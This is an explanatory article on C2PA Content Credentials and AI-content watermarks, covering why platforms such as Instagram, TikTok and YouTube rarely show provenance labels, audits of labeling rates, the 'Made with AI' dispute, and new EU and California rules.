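Someone with a suspicious picture doesn't know which company's tool made it, so they may have to try each company's detector. If none finds a mark, the picture could still come from a generator that doesn't add watermarks, or an edit may have damaged the watermark. Weatherbed warned in May that nobody would benefit from a standards war between SynthID and C2PA. C2PA's shared list and lookup system could let one program handle many watermarks, including private ones, but only if their owners take part.

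Security concerns make watermark detectors harder to share, because attackers can use a public detector to test whether they have defeated the mark. Checking a digital signature, by contrast, doesn't help anyone forge one. Young and colleagues recommend extra safeguards, such as multiple watermarks, before companies open their detectors to the public. Meta's daily limit may be one such safeguard, though it makes the tool less useful to honest viewers with many pictures to check.

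## What platforms show the viewer

The Verge reported that platforms such as X and Reddit don't display C2PA data, so the public couldn't easily see it for two news photographs of the attempted assassination of Donald Trump at a Pennsylvania rally on 13 July 2024. Evan Vucci of the Associated Press photographed Trump raising his fist, and Doug Mills of The New York Times took a picture that seemed to show the bullet in flight. According to The Verge, both pictures came from a C2PA-compliant Sony camera.

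The cameras could sign pictures, but they may not have signed these. Vucci used an Alpha 9 III, according to Sony Alpha Rumors' *Evan Vucci shot this Trump image with the Sony A9III*, and Mills used an Alpha 1, according to Logically Facts' *No, a photographer at the July 13 Trump rally didn't know about*. Sony (2024) had announced that March that signing needed a separate licence, open only to some news organisations. This was still the case the following January, according to PetaPixel's *Sony Seeks Image Authenticity* (2025). The Associated Press and the Times are the kind of organisations Sony meant the licence for, but The Verge didn't report whether either photographer had switched signing on. The Times published Mills's camera settings, but a digital camera records those whether or not it signs the picture. The case therefore shows that X and Reddit had no way to display a credential,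 but it doesn't show that they withheld one.

A visible credential would have been useful that weekend. Reporters ran Vucci's photo through AI detection tools, according to GeekWire's *AI tools help reporters separate fact from fiction*. In August, *No, this isn't an AI-generated photo of Trump raising his fist* (O'Rourke, 2024) was still rebutting posts that called the photo fake because Trump had six fingers. The sixth finger appeared only in an altered copy. The Verge noted that, like the platforms, The New York Times doesn't visibly flag credentials to readers, even though it backs the standard and uses them to authenticate photos.

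OpenAI attached credentials to every Sora clip, so there is less doubt that they existed. Weatherbed's main example looks like security-camera footage of a man catching a baby that has fallen from an apartment window. It had almost two million views on TikTok and no visible AI label, and thousands of commenters were questioning whether it was real. Someone appears to have blurred out the Sora watermark, so the clip had probably been through an editing program before it reached TikTok, and there may have been no credential left for TikTok to read.

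### Where the labels were

In October 2025 Weatherbed described the labels on Instagram, TikTok and YouTube as either barely visible or hidden in collapsed descriptions. YouTube had a more prominent label for Shorts, its short videos, but used it only on sensitive topics. LinkedIn, which she didn't describe, puts a small "Cr" mark in the upper left corner of a credentialed image. Kotok showed this with one of his own photos in *Here's how to trust online photos, really*. Facebook and Instagram checked files for C2PA data but in 2024 used it only to flag AI, so a photographer with a valid credential got no benefit from it.

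The companies gave The Verge few details. Meta said it was continuing to implement C2PA and evaluating its labels. OpenAI referred The Verge to its blog posts and help page, and TikTok, Amazon and Google had not commented by publication. X pointed to its policy against deceptive AI media but didn't explain how it enforced the policy, beyond user reports and community notes. When Parsons pitched the standard to X's owner, Elon Musk, at the 2023 AI Safety Summit, Musk replied, "That sounds like a good idea, we should probably do it."

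### The "Made with AI" dispute

Meta had already tried a more visible label, and it went badly. In May 2024, the company began tagging posts "Made with AI" when it found C2PA data or similar industry tags in the file. Photographers soon saw the tag on real pictures. TechCrunch's *Meta is tagging real photos as ‘Made with AI,’ say photographers* (2024) gives the example of a photo of a cricket team celebrating a title. According to Lawler in *Instagram’s ‘Made with AI’ label swapped out for ‘AI info’*, former White House photographer Pete Souza got the tag on a basketball picture he had taken on film 40 years earlier. Souza suspected that Adobe's cropping tool had triggered the label, and said Instagram kept it even after he unchecked it.

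The tests in PetaPixel's *This is What Makes Instagram Flag Your Photo as ‘Made With AI’* (2024) explain much of the anger. PetaPixel removed a speck from a beach photo with Generative Fill, an AI tool in Photoshop, and Instagram labeled the photo. Photoshop's older retouching brushes could have removed the speck without triggering the label. Using Generative Fill to replace a dog with a kitten produced the same label. Lightroom's Generative Remove, which uses the same Adobe AI, didn't trigger the label because Adobe wasn't yet attaching credentials to its results. Pictures made entirely by the online version of Stable Diffusion also went unlabeled.

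Adobe blamed Meta, and Parsons argued that platforms should call an image AI-made only if AI generated all of it, and should let viewers open the full record for anything else. Meta replied that it relied on other companies' indicators and was working with them to improve the results. Some photographers sided with Meta and wanted any use of AI disclosed. On 1 July Meta changed the wording to "AI info", as PetaPixel's *Instagram Changes ‘Made with AI’ Label to ‘AI Info’ After Widespread Backlash* (2024) reported, but kept the explanation behind the label. In September it moved the label into the post's menu for pictures that AI had only edited, according to PetaPixel's *Instagram is Changing How It Labels AI Content, Again* (2024).

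The beach photo's credential accurately recorded that someone had used generative AI, but that doesn't settle whether removing a speck deserves the same notice as adding a kitten. Parsons's rule exempts the beach photo from that notice, but it exempts the kitten too. Meta's September change has the same effect for viewers who don't open the menu. A real photo of a street with a fire added would also get the less prominent label. A better rule would depend on whether the edit changed what the picture appears to show, but software can't determine that from a record that someone used Generative Fill.

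### Counting the labels

Weatherbed reported impressions, while Indicator measured how often platforms label AI content. Over three weeks in 2025, Indicator published 516 posts containing AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labeled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest had the highest rate, at 55%. TikTok labeled only clips from its own AI tool, which matches what Weatherbed saw when people reposted Sora videos there. The companies that responded didn't dispute the findings.

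In Indicator's second audit, in spring 2026, LinkedIn and Pinterest labeled 67% of the AI content, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labeled 15 of 105 images (14%) and was the only platform that hadn't improved. It failed partly because Meta's own generator apparently left out credentials.

Both audits count a label whatever led the platform to apply it, so they don't measure C2PA alone. The percentages also depend heavily on which tools the auditors chose. In 2025, for instance, TikTok's score could only reflect the share of test clips made with TikTok's own tool. The 2026 test used only generators from Google, Meta and OpenAI, which have promised to mark their output, so it was a fairly easy test. The labeling rate for AI content in a real feed is probably lower, because some of it comes from tools that don't mark their output.

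Low rates like these don't require any one company to fail completely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 70 of every 100 AI videos start out with a credential, that half of those credentials are intact when the platform checks the file, and that the platform labels 60% of the videos where it finds one:

100 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 21

Viewers get a label on 21 videos. If a third of viewers notice each label, the average viewer notices about seven. Labels would reach viewers on only 30 videos if every video had credentials attached, 35 if platforms displayed all the credentials they received, or 42 if no credentials were lost along the way. Any one company can therefore truthfully say that its own effort won't achieve much until the others do their part. This is a good reason to have an industry body, but it also gives each company a convenient excuse.

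### Do platforms want the labels to work?

Weatherbed suspects that money is a big part of why Content Credentials rarely reach users. She noted in October 2025 that Meta and OpenAI each run a platform for AI-generated video, and in May 2026 that Google supplies both the fakes and the remedy. Boucher, a blogger, quotes a stronger claim from a Verge article about why platforms won't let users filter out AI posts: "They want you to embrace the slop factory." He thinks most people like this material or at least engage with it. If he is right, platforms have even less reason to help anyone avoid it.

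The evidence that platforms deliberately hide AI content is mixed. In 2024 Meta put AI labels on too many real photos, which a company trying to hide AI would be unlikely to do. LinkedIn tied for first in Indicator's second audit even though its owner, Microsoft, sells AI tools. In the first audit, Google and Meta often failed to label the output of their own generators, which could be due to self-interest or neglect.

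Parsons's explanation is that standards take time. He told The Verge in 2024 that implementations were "few and far between" and that this was natural, and told Indicator in 2025 that he expected more platforms to display the data in the coming months. Four of the five platforms then improved, so his prediction deserves some credit, though they started from a low base. Ibrahim of Truepic saw the difficulty as one of design. He said the files already hold enough information, but someone has to work out how to show it without reducing every picture to "all generative AI or all authentic".

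The "Made with AI" dispute shows that Ibrahim's problem is real for edited photographs, but Indicator tested wholly synthetic images and videos, which even Adobe agrees platforms should label. Brendan Quinn, who runs the press standards body IPTC, told Indicator that platforms have the talent to implement C2PA "tomorrow" and lack only the will. He seems right that platforms haven't made it a priority, though "tomorrow" is surely too soon given how many separate companies have to cooperate.

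Creators' anger about false labels suggests a more ordinary commercial motive for showing few labels. A photographer whose work is falsely labeled may complain publicly or stop posting, but a missing label usually upsets nobody in particular. A platform that wanted only to keep its creators happy would therefore label too little, even if it made no money from AI.

### Whether labels help the people who see them

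Most of this argument assumes that viewers would benefit from better labels. *C2PA Provenance Labels Increase Trust in News Platforms Across Western Countries* (Trattner, Forstner and colleagues) tested part of that assumption on 6,114 people in the United States, Britain and Norway in late 2024. Each participant saw six previews of news articles from two outlets, one of which the public trusts more than the other. The researchers left the pictures unlabeled or put one of three labels under them: a Content Credentials logo, a short summary of the picture's source, or a full panel with the verification and edit history.

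Without a credential, trust in the outlet averaged about 3.9 on a seven-point scale. The logo raised it by 0.13, the summary by 0.29 and the full panel by 0.50. Among Americans, the logo alone made no difference. The gains were slightly larger for the less trusted outlets.

This is good news for publishers, but it doesn't show that people got better at telling real pictures from fake ones. The researchers used no AI-generated images, filled in the edit histories with placeholder text, and displayed the labels more prominently than a busy feed would. An earlier experiment by Feng and colleagues (2023), which Trattner and colleagues summarize, came closer to testing this. It found that provenance labels in a social media setting helped people spot manipulative content but also lowered their trust in credible sources.

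Most of the benefit seems to come from the details, which few people open. According to Meta's *Labeling AI Content*, Instagram displayed "AI info" labels more than a trillion times over 29 days in October 2024, and users clicked or otherwise acted on them more than 60 million times, or roughly once for every 17,000 displays. Meta counts a display whenever the label loads, whether or not anyone looks at it, and some people may read the label and feel no need to click. Still, a design that puts the details behind a tap will leave nearly everyone with only the logo, which had the least effect in the experiment.

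### What changed in 2026

YouTube made the clearest improvement. *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators* announced that the label for realistic AI content would move to just below the player on long videos and onto the picture itself on Shorts. In May, YouTube also began labeling videos automatically when its systems detected significant photorealistic AI use. Creators can overrule the system, except in a few cases, such as when C2PA data shows that AI generated the whole video. The credential can therefore keep a label in place when the creator disagrees, which a creator's own disclosure can't do. YouTube added that a label doesn't by itself affect recommendations or earnings.

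The same month, Google announced that Chrome and Search would let people check images for both SynthID and Content Credentials. Weatherbed saw this as a possible workaround for sites that don't display this information. It should save people from having to find a specialist checking page, but it can't read a deleted credential, and it only helps people who are suspicious enough to check.

Google also said that Instagram would start using C2PA data to mark pictures taken with a camera. PetaPixel had asked for something similar in 2024, and it would finally reward honest photographers for signing their work. Meta didn't answer Weatherbed's questions about which cameras would qualify. If only a few do, most real photos will lack the mark.

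In September, two years after the beach photo, users still had much the same complaint about Instagram's AI labels. They were finding the labels on photos edited with ordinary tools, such as the background remover in the design program Canva, while AI-generated pictures went unlabeled, according to gen-ai.news' *Instagram’s AI detection is a mess (again)* (2026), a summary of reporting by The Verge. The cause wasn't clear.

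On 2 December Meta tried putting pressure on uploaders instead. *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Instagram and Facebook will stop recommending realistic AI images, video and audio that lack a label, as well as repeat offenders' accounts to new people. Minor edits and obvious cartoons are exempt. Creators whose posts Meta catches can add the label or ask for a review. *Instagram to stop recommending realistic AI-generated posts without labels* (Sunnetci, 2026) adds that a label won't reduce a post's reach, and that Instagram has begun warning people before they post when their file contains signs of AI. The new rule is stricter and also covers images. An older Meta help page required labels on realistic video and audio but not on images.

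Uploaders now have an incentive to label AI images, since they lose nothing by doing so and risk losing some of their audience if they don't. But Meta can penalize only what it detects. If its systems still caught about 14% of AI images, as in Indicator's spring audit, six out of seven unlabeled ones would escape, though the systems may have improved since then. Instagram concedes that its systems "may not always get this right", and Hutchinson (2026), in *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling*, expects more false positives. These will matter more than they did in 2024, when mistaken labels embarrassed photographers, because a mistaken penalty now reduces views.

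### What the law requires

David Evan Harris, who helped write California's AI Transparency Act, told Indicator that its second audit showed the companies' voluntary commitments "cannot be taken seriously". He has an obvious stake in that conclusion, but binding requirements have begun to take effect.

Under the European Union's AI Act, companies that make new AI generators have had to mark the output in a machine-readable form since 2 August 2026, and people who use AI professionally to make deepfakes have to disclose it. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving companies more time to comply for generators already on the market. Neither duty requires TikTok to show a label on a clip that someone reposts for fun.

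California's act, as amended in October 2025, set the same August date for large AI generators, which must embed a hidden disclosure in their output, offer users a visible one and provide a free detection tool. Its duties for large platforms, which start on 1 January 2027, address Weatherbed's complaint much more directly. Platforms will have to look for provenance data that follows an established standard and tell users about it, and they may not knowingly remove it where keeping it is technically feasible. From 2028, makers of cameras and phones must give owners of new devices the option of recording provenance.
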